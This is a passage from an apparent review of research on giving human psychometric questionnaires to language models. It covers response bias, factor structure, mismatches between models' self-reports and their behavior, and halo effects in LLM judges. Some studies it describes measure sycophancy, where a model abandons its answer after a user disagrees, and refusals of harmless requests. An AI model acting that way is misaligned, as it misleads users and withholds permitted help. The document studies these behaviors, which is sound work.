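Bias can also make answers appear to follow meaning. If a scale has no reverse-keyed items, models that favor high numbers will score high on every item. The items will then correlate, and a researcher may conclude that the models answered similar statements consistently. If the scale includes reverse-keyed items, the same bias will produce low scores on those items after reversal and high scores on the rest.

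If the trait accounts for a share *T* of the variation in single answers, bias accounts for a share *B*, and a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items in a long scale is about *T* + *B*(1 − 2*p*)². The table compares two invented groups of respondents.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Mostly bias (*T* = 0.05, *B* = 0.55) | Mostly trait (*T* = 0.30, *B* = 0.04) |
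|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern in 29 instruments, including the Big Five scales, risk questionnaires and risk decision tasks. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, higher than people's. On balanced instruments, the models' average fell to about zero, while people's answers still correlated. The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower its average item correlation tended to be (r = −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people). This relationship also held when the models could see their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them, so lacking that chance does not explain it.

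Any test of whether similar items correlate in models' answers therefore has to separate the two sources of correlation, because most pairs of similar items in a questionnaire point in the same direction and bias alone would make them correlate.

Repeating the questionnaire does not solve this problem. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that answers from repeated administrations contain stable information about each model, although the profiles also depend on the language. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is also stable, at least within one type of instrument. So a profile can be repeatable and specific to a model without describing the traits in the questionnaire.

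### The search for the intended factors

For their factor analysis, Sühr and his co-workers used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire and 100 short character descriptions. One character was a vegan with a marketing job who practiced yoga and meditated. The three models answered as each character, first with each item in a new conversation and then with all items in one conversation. The researchers also ran a version without characters, in which they supplied one of the five possible answers to the first item and let the model answer the rest.

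None of these arrangements produced the five human factors. GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the other two models showed little. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, depends on how strongly the items of a scale correlate. It still reached 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people, so high reliability evidently does not guarantee the intended factors.

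However, the missing factors are weaker evidence than they seem. Factors can only appear along dimensions on which the respondents differ, and knowing that someone is a vegan in marketing reveals little about how anxious or orderly that person is. A language model could understand every item perfectly and still have no reason to vary its answers along five dimensions. People's answers to the other questionnaire also fitted a strict five-factor model poorly, with a fit index of 0.71, where psychologists usually require 0.95. Among the language models, GPT-4 had the best fit, at 0.58.

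Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, ran the models repeatedly instead of using characters. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, varying the temperature between 0 and 1. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six dimensions of personality, and the other measures dark traits such as sadism and entitlement.

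GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the answers about dark traits had too little in common to form any factors. Their answers to the HEXACO questionnaire did not form the six intended factors, whereas the human answers mostly grouped as expected. Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in models as in humans, and that such traits may not exist in models.

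Their design can hardly support the stronger conclusion, because all the variation within each model came from random picks and changes in temperature. Small day-to-day changes in the answers of a person with a stable personality need not fall into the same factors as the differences between people. Changes in temperature can also create correlations. A low temperature might make a model always give 5 to a statement about honesty and 1 to "I enjoy seeing people hurt". A higher temperature would move both averages toward the middle of the scale. As temperature varied across runs, the scores on any two items that usually receive a 5 would tend to rise and fall together, whether or not their meanings were related.

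Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, tested six models on a questionnaire about four styles of humor. No model's answers recovered the four styles, and the correlations showed little similarity to the human pattern, which was closely similar across subsamples of people. Münker concluded that models represent psychological concepts fundamentally differently from people. However, when Hamada and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how similar pairs of items were, its judgments matched the human correlations between scales to some extent. A model may therefore be able to judge which statements belong together without organizing its answers about itself that way.

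Some models' answers only partly reproduce a questionnaire's intended factors, in ways consistent with an influence of meaning. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, a 2025 study of a questionnaire on how students regulate their learning, found that three models did not group reverse-keyed items with the rest of their trait. Claude and Gemini came closer, but merged three of the intended factors, possibly because all three concern ways of understanding and remembering material. In Gemini's answers, a reverse-keyed statement about having trouble picking out the main ideas in a text joined the items about test anxiety. All these items are complaints, so their similar tone may explain the grouping.

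In other studies, the answers correlate too strongly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer 68 items about work as those employees would. On a work engagement questionnaire, the factors in 10 models' answers matched the human factors no better than randomly shuffled items could. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) gives the typical results for such models.

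| Measure | Typical model | The same 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Share of variation in the largest dimension | 0.49 | 0.33 |

A language model that answers a questionnaire for an employee it knows only from a profile is in much the same position as Passini and Norman's students, who rated people they had never spoken to. The model also exaggerates how much different qualities go together, as the raters at Newcomb's summer camp did. The camp ratings were checked against recorded behavior, but the model's answers are checked against the employees' own answers.

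Similarity in meaning probably does not explain all of this excess, because it should mainly raise the correlations among items about the same thing, not create a single dimension that accounts for half of the variation. One overall judgment, such as how contented the employee is, would explain that dimension better. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls this pattern factorial collapse and attributes it to training that makes models agreeable or inclined to give socially desirable answers.

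The intended factors could also appear only because models learned them from published questionnaires, which Lin, like Hommel and Arslan, warns may have been in the training data. In the Lithuanian survey, models rarely recalled items verbatim (at most 4.7%), and recall was unrelated to how closely a model matched people. A model could still have learned which items go together without being able to recite them.

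### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for whatever structure models' answers have instead of testing whether the answers fit a human structure. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, emotion, thinking style, values and well-being. Each request contained one item, its answer scale and the questionnaire's instructions, and did not specify who was answering.

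For each questionnaire, they extracted the dimension along which the models' answers differed most and gave each model one score on it. They then ran a principal components analysis on the 45 scores for each of the 50 models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%.

The first component would be about this large if every pair of questionnaire scores correlated at 0.46. With 45 unrelated scores from 50 models, it would account for about 8% of the variance by chance. The models therefore differ in a similar way on questionnaires about very different subjects. Ignoring signs, the component correlated at 0.94 with the score for mindfulness and at 0.93 with the scores for HEXACO personality and difficulties in regulating emotion.

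The 47.1% refers to the questionnaire scores, not the individual answers. The study's HEXACO questionnaire has 100 items and measures six dimensions, but it entered the final analysis as a single number. The first step also favors a common component, because if models differ in one general habit, that habit is likely to be the largest dimension in many questionnaires. The first step would then repeatedly select that habit and discard much of the rest.

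Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a willingness to claim inner experience, and call it the "Pinocchio dimension". They compared the models' ordinary answers with those the models gave when simulating a typical human. On some items, the models disagreed less when simulating a human, and a score based on those items correlated with the component at 0.86. Models apparently disagree more about whether to claim mental images, feelings and inner speech for themselves than about what people are like.

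Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, also rated what the items indicate about a person. Among 289 items, those about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (0.23), while socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively (−0.39). Six such ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, and some of the remaining variation must be noise.

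The component probably reflects more than a preference for high or low numbers, because that preference alone would make every item correlate with it in the same direction. For example, agreement with statements about emotional overwhelm rose with the component, while agreement with some statements about loneliness fell. But unlike Meyer and colleagues, Plisiecki and colleagues did not separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, so bias may still contribute.

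If the interpretation is right, the answers depend on an aspect of meaning that personality questionnaires are seldom designed to measure. "I feel things deeply" and "I often feel dizzy" belong to different scales in questionnaires for humans. A model trained to deny having experiences would reject both statements, and one without such training might accept both. The two answers would then correlate across models even though the statements are not very similar.

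### The missing test of item similarity

Plisiecki and colleagues also tried to use the wording of 1,324 items to predict how strongly each would correlate with the component. The predictions matched the actual values at 0.262. Items about bodily symptoms and distress tended to correlate more positively with the component, and items about organizations and hospitality more negatively.

This analysis tests whether wording predicts one number for each item, the item's link to the component. It does not test D'Andrade and Shweder's hypothesis, which concerns the correlation between every pair of items (875,826 pairs for 1,324 items).

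Similarity in meaning can predict how items correlate with each other without predicting their links to the component. Suppose two items about punctuality correlate at 0.80 with each other, two items about music do the same, and none of the four correlates with the component. Similarity in meaning would predict the pairs perfectly, but there would be no links to the component to predict. Knowing the links does not determine the correlation between two items either. If both correlate with the component at 0.50, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.50² − (1 − 0.50²) to 0.50² + (1 − 0.50²), or from −0.50 to 1.

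The figure of 0.262 would also probably be lower for new items, because the researchers fitted the prediction to the same items they used to test it. Even without allowing for this, wording explains only about 7% of the variation in the items' links to the component.

No published study seems to have regressed the correlations among models' own answers on the similarity of the items, as Arnulf and his colleagues did with people's answers. The closest is an experiment in *LLMs as survey respondents*, which tested whether models predict people's answers better than a simple rule based on embeddings. The researchers hid some of each respondent's answers to two surveys about vehicles, then filled them in using three language models and the rule. The rule chose whichever answer was closest in embedding to one the person had already given. The table shows how well the completed data reproduced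 the pattern of human covariances when 20% of the answers were known. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Survey | Three language models | Rule with two kinds of embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.71 and 0.74 |
| Light electric vehicles | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The models did much better than the rule on automated vehicles but no better on light electric vehicles. The data from the automated vehicle survey are public, so the models may have been trained on them, but the data from the other survey are not. The researchers suggest that when models had neither memorized data nor enough known answers, they may have relied on general similarity in meaning, as the rule does. This is plausible but unproven, because the experiment compares each method only with people, and two methods can match people equally well while making quite different mistakes.

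Researchers could use the data that Plisiecki and colleagues have released to test directly whether meaning affects the correlations. They would calculate the correlation between every pair of items across the 50 models and compare it with how similar the two items are in meaning, keeping the signs. To remove the effect of bias, they would have to compare pairs that point in the same direction with pairs that point in opposite directions. If bias alone produced the correlations, similar and dissimilar pairs would correlate equally. With 50 models, chance typically moves each correlation by about 0.14, but even a modest effect of meaning should be visible across so many pairs.

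### Trait or command of trait words?

Persona prompting gives the best results for the intended traits. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They made 1,250 versions of each questionnaire by combining 50 short descriptions of people with different instructions and answer scales. One description mentions mushroom ravioli, a mother who works at a bank and a job in an animal shelter.

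The researchers gave the models one item at a time, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Any consistency between answers therefore had to come from the model or the rest of the prompt. For each item, the researchers took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

Besides reliability, Serapio-García and colleagues required a model's extraversion scores on a 300-item questionnaire to correlate with its extraversion scores on a separate 44-item one, and clearly more strongly than with its scores for other traits. Scores on 11 further tests had to relate to the Big Five as they do in people. Some models met these standards. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better.

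A preference for high or low numbers cannot easily explain this success. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait on the 300-item questionnaire are reverse-keyed, so under standard scoring, bias would lower reliability instead of raising it. Meyer and colleagues found such strong bias on this same questionnaire, but the two findings are compatible. As in the example of three models and three characters, bias can dominate the differences between models while the meaning of the items shapes the answers that one model gives for different characters.

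However, most of these tests start with scores for the five traits, so they don't check whether the items group into those traits. Serapio-García and colleagues examined the factors only in an exploratory analysis. The agreement between the two questionnaires is also weaker evidence than agreement between two different kinds of measure, because both questionnaires ask about talking to people, worrying and being organized in similar words. A model that answers according to the meaning of the words would pass these tests even if it had nothing like a trait.

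The researchers also tried to change the models' scores by using 104 trait adjectives to describe a character. Each trait had nine levels, so a character might be slightly or extremely talkative, for example. The scores moved as intended. In a similar experiment with a clinical personality inventory, *MindShift* (2025) found that the scores of large Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models moved in the prompted direction 95–100% of the time. It concluded that the inventory is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models.

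That conclusion does not follow. If a prompt describes someone as very talkative and the model then agrees that this person talks a lot, the model has used "talkative" correctly. An actor who reads the same description could fill in the questionnaire just as well, and nobody would take the answers as a measure of the actor's own personality. The experiment would be good evidence of a trait if the model kept some characteristic level of it across many roles, but here the model succeeds by changing its answers to match each prompt.

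Even clean factors would not show whether a model's answers reflect behavior or the meaning of words, because the prompts can produce those factors. Suppose a researcher prompts a model with characters described as talkative or silent and, independently, as punctual or late. If the model answers according to the meanings of these words, its answers will yield one factor for sociability and another for punctuality. If the researcher instead makes every talkative character punctual and every silent one late, the same model's answers will yield a single factor. In both cases, the factors reflect how the researcher combined the adjectives.

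Answers about qualities the prompt leaves out would be more informative. Researchers could describe characters only as more or less talkative and then ask how adventurous, kind and punctual they are. Any correlation between talkativeness and those answers would come from the model, since the prompt contains no information about the other qualities. If the correlations were strongest for the words closest in meaning to "talkative", the model would be doing what D'Andrade thought human raters do when they connect "talkative" with "adventurous".

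## Language models' answers compared with their behavior

A language model can answer a personality questionnaire consistently and still behave quite differently from how it describes itself. Researchers have therefore begun to record models' behavior separately, and most have found that a model's answers predict its behavior poorly. However, they have mainly compared answers with behavior one trait at a time, while the systematic distortion hypothesis concerns the correlations among traits.

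### The three matrices for language models

Suppose researchers ask 50 models to rate themselves on statements such as "I apologize often", "I add warnings to my answers" and "I use exclamation marks". They then send every model the same everyday requests and count the apologies, warnings and exclamation marks in the replies. Correlating the ratings across the models gives the answer matrix, and correlating the counts gives the behavior matrix. The meaning matrix can come from people's ratings of how similar the statements are, or from similarities computed by an embedding program. The table shows what different results would suggest.

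| Answers and meaning | Answers and behavior | Behavior and meaning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The clusters in the answers come from wording, not from the models' behavior |
| High | High | High | The answers may be accurate, or wording may happen to produce the same pattern |
| Low | High | Low | The answers contain information about behavior that meaning does not supply |
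| Low | Low | High | Behaviors cluster as the words suggest, but something else shapes the answers, such as a preference for high numbers |
| Low | Low | Low | Answers and behavior have unrelated patterns, or the measurements are too noisy |

If models' questionnaire answers reflect the meaning of the words rather than the models' behavior, models that rate themselves high on apologizing will also rate themselves high on adding warnings, because both suggest caution. But the models that apologize most in their replies will not be the ones that warn most. Shweder and D'Andrade reported this pattern in people and attributed it to faulty memory. That explanation hardly fits a model, which normally has no record of its other conversations when it answers a questionnaire, although training may have given it some information about how it usually replies.

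If all three matrices match, researchers can hold meaning constant, as with the partial correlations for Shweder and D'Andrade's review, and test whether the answer matrix still matches the behavior matrix. They also need to compare answers with behavior on each trait separately, because the two matrices could match even if no model could accurately report how often it apologizes, as in the example of the guessed bedrooms and bathrooms.

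### Questionnaires and replies to everyday questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares two kinds of profile for eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The first kind comes from four questionnaires: a long and a short one on the Big Five, and a long and a short one on ten basic values, such as power and benevolence.

The second comes from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait or value if these ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' questionnaire scores for it. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, without asking the models to write anything. A model scored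 high on agreeableness if it assigned a high probability to agreeable replies.

They then ranked the traits and values within each profile and correlated the rankings. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Profiles compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

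The correlation between a model's replies and its answers to the long Big Five questionnaire ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. With only five traits, unrelated rankings typically correlate at about 0.5 or −0.5 by chance, so the averages are more informative than any single model's result. The averages show that a model's highest-scoring traits on a questionnaire are often not the ones its replies favor. However, they compare the order of traits within each model, so they don't test whether the correlations between traits across models match.

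The researchers also tested whether items for the same trait received similar scores from a model. On the long Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in item scores, compared with 9% expected by chance. For the long values questionnaire, the figures were 53% and 23%. For the replies, the intended trait or value explained no more of the variation than expected by chance.

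This contrast exaggerates the models' inconsistency, because the replies are weak indicators of the intended value even for people. When the researchers scored the same replies using people's ratings, the intended value explained only about 8% of the variation, compared with 2% expected by chance. Still, the human ratings had some structure, unlike the models' probabilities.

### Can models recognize what an item measures?

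To explain the difference, the researchers gave models an item with the definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the correct matches and makes few false ones. The average score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires but 0.09 for the replies. For example, one Big Five item mentions a "forgiving nature", which suggests agreeableness, whereas a reply linked to the same trait discusses whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

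A model may recognize a trait without using it to choose an answer, so the researchers also reworded all 84 items on the two long questionnaires to make the traits and values less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24% for the Big Five, with a drop in all eight models. For values it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models, and this smaller drop could be due to chance.

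This is close to testing whether wording itself produces consistent answers, and the Big Five result suggests that it does. But the reworded items also describe different behavior, since a talkative person may well stop talking when everyone else does. If people's answers to the reworded items also became less consistent, the drop would be little evidence about models in particular.

In four models tested before and after training to follow instructions, the share of variation explained by the intended value rose from 42% to 61% on the original values questionnaire but stayed at 45% on the reworded one. The training therefore seems to strengthen the models' response to recognizable value words. The increase was smaller for the reworded items in all four models, but four models are too few for a conventionally significant result.

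Recognition may also affect answers through social desirability. A model that recognizes several items as measures of agreeableness may endorse them all because its training favors that trait. The items would then receive similar scores for this reason as well as because of their similar wording.

### Self-reported traits and behavior on tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured behavior with tasks instead of prewritten replies. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, and tested them for risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. For sycophancy, they checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

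About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, 64% were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the last figure was clearly above chance.

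The figures for individual models are weaker evidence than they appear, because Han and his co-workers analyzed each model separately. A model's scores therefore varied only across three system prompts, three temperatures and repeated runs. Much of that variation is random, and random variation in the answers cannot predict random variation in a separate task. A model whose self-ratings of agreeableness are always higher than other models' might also give in to users more often, but analyzing each model separately cannot detect this.

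Their experiment with personas avoids this problem because it deliberately changes the self-description. When a prompt described an agreeable character, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose strongly, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A self-regulated character changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. Lin points out that a score measures an attribute only if changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Here the prompt changed the score with little sign of a change in the related behavior. However, an agreeable character might still keep its moral judgment when someone disagrees, so a different task might have shown a larger effect.

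*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a similar result for demographic personas, such as a person over 80. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers in ways that resembled real differences between groups of Europeans, with an average cosine of 0.60 on the long values questionnaire. The changes in the probabilities of replies showed almost no resemblance to those differences, with a cosine of −0.03.

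Han and colleagues tested links between individual traits and individual tasks. They also studied how the traits relate to each other in the questionnaire answers, but did not compare those relations with the correlations among tasks.

### Twenty-five models from 2026

Questionnaires written for people might fail simply because models do not differ in human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding unrequested detail or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their answers formed five factors:

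- responsiveness (adapting to the user)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusal)
- boldness (originality and strong opinions)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help)

Each model also wrote 100 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the scores correlated across the 25 models.

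| Factor | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with model ratings | Human with model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports mostly agreed with neither. Random error in the human ratings cannot explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity may be an exception, but Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

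Language models' answers about themselves may differ from their behavior partly because the answers depend on the kind of question. Contreras had the models rate their agreement with statements about their tendencies and also choose among possible responses to described scenarios involving the same tendencies. The order of the models on one measure was unrelated to their order on the other (a correlation of −0.07).

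Contreras compared answers with behavior one factor at a time. Comparing the whole pattern of correlations between factors would be difficult because five factors form only ten pairs, and the correlations in the answers change with the method of calculation. For example, deference and guardedness correlated at 0.09 as extracted factors but at −0.64 when Contreras correlated the models' average scores.

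### How judges can bring word meanings back

A judge who rates the replies on trait words may connect those words in the same way as the respondent. Scaled coding by a single observer carries the same risk. If the answer matrix correlates with the meaning matrix at 0.80, and a judge's ratings of the replies correlate with it at 0.70, the answers and the ratings would correlate at 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56, even if nothing else connected them. A researcher could mistake this correlation for proof that the questionnaire predicts behavior. Holding meaning constant would remove the false match, but only if the meaning matrix captured the associations that the respondent and the judge share.

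The risk is probably greater when the judge is a language model, because respondent and judge have learned from similar text. In Contreras's study, models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings of their replies but only 0.18 with human ratings, although no model judge rated models from its own company. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain the gap. But responsiveness was the only one of five factors with a clear difference, and chance could produce one such result. Across all five factors, self-reports matched the model judges' ratings barely better than the human ratings.

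### Do model judges' scores correlate too strongly?

Researchers who use language models to grade texts have measured the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression can influence separate scores. The halo effect differs from an influence of word meaning, but both raise the correlations among ratings.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 score summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most correlations among its scores were significantly higher than those among human experts' scores. They also altered texts in 18 ways, each meant to damage only one quality, such as by adding spelling mistakes. They report that even GPT-4 confused the criteria. This test is better evidence than the correlations alone, because fluent summaries may really be more coherent.

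*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. The scores for correctness, completeness and style correlated with a single factor at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Correctness and style have little meaning in common, so a general impression seems a more likely cause than word similarity. But models that give correct answers may also write well, and a factor analysis of one judge's scores cannot separate these explanations.

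Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove such real connections. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five skills. Scores for different skills correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to be good at all five. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from factors such as essay quality and judge severity, and correlated the prediction errors. These correlations averaged 0.26 and varied by judge from 0.15 to 0.49.

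When the models and trained human raters scored essays from the same sets on the same traits, the humans showed a stronger halo effect. A comparison with trained human raters of other essays, whose values were between 0.00 and 0.26, had suggested the opposite.

| Essay set | Typical model judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open because the values depend so much on how they are calculated. For example, the human raters' values rose when the analysis included the models. These results therefore do not show that model judges are worse than people in this respect, but neither group's ratings can be assumed to record behavior accurately.

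When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a new conversation, the typical excess correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so scoring the skills together must have added some of the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method for this reason. However, a judge asked only about patience can still infer it from a kind remark, so separate judgments cannot remove associations between the words themselves.

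Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine model judges correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges (9 / [1 + 8 × 0.39]). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were assessing items with correct answers, not rating traits, but the results support Berman and Kenny's objection to averaging.

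All this evidence concerns the quality of texts and answers. To find out whether word meaning raises the correlations between traits in judges' personality ratings, researchers would have to compare those correlations with how similar the trait words are in meaning.

### Counting acts instead

A program that counts words or exclamation marks does not rely on an impression of the writer, so it cannot confuse one trait with another. Contreras found that models' self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the length of their replies. Human ratings of verbosity correlated with length at 0.44, and model ratings at 0.87.

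Counts can still measure the wrong thing. Contreras also counted phrases that usually signal a refusal, and found that human raters tended to judge models that used more of them as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42). Contreras did not interpret this count because it disagreed with the raters. That is reasonable if the raters were right, but researchers who keep only the counts that agree with trait ratings may discard evidence that the ratings are wrong. Self-reported guardedness correlated at 0.39 with the refusal phrases, although with so few models the true correlation could be close to zero.

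More complex acts have to be sorted into categories, and the results can depend heavily on how researchers do the sorting. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a procedure for classifying the reasoning errors of 12 models. About half of the failures fitted more than one category, but the procedure checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned only one. Swapping two of the checks changed the most common type of error in 11 of the 12 models. Across all possible orders, the share of failures assigned to one category varied by 50 percentage points.

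Romer and Revelle objected to the same practice in human studies. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how often a model performs acts that cannot overlap, such as using an exclamation mark and changing a correct answer when a user objects.
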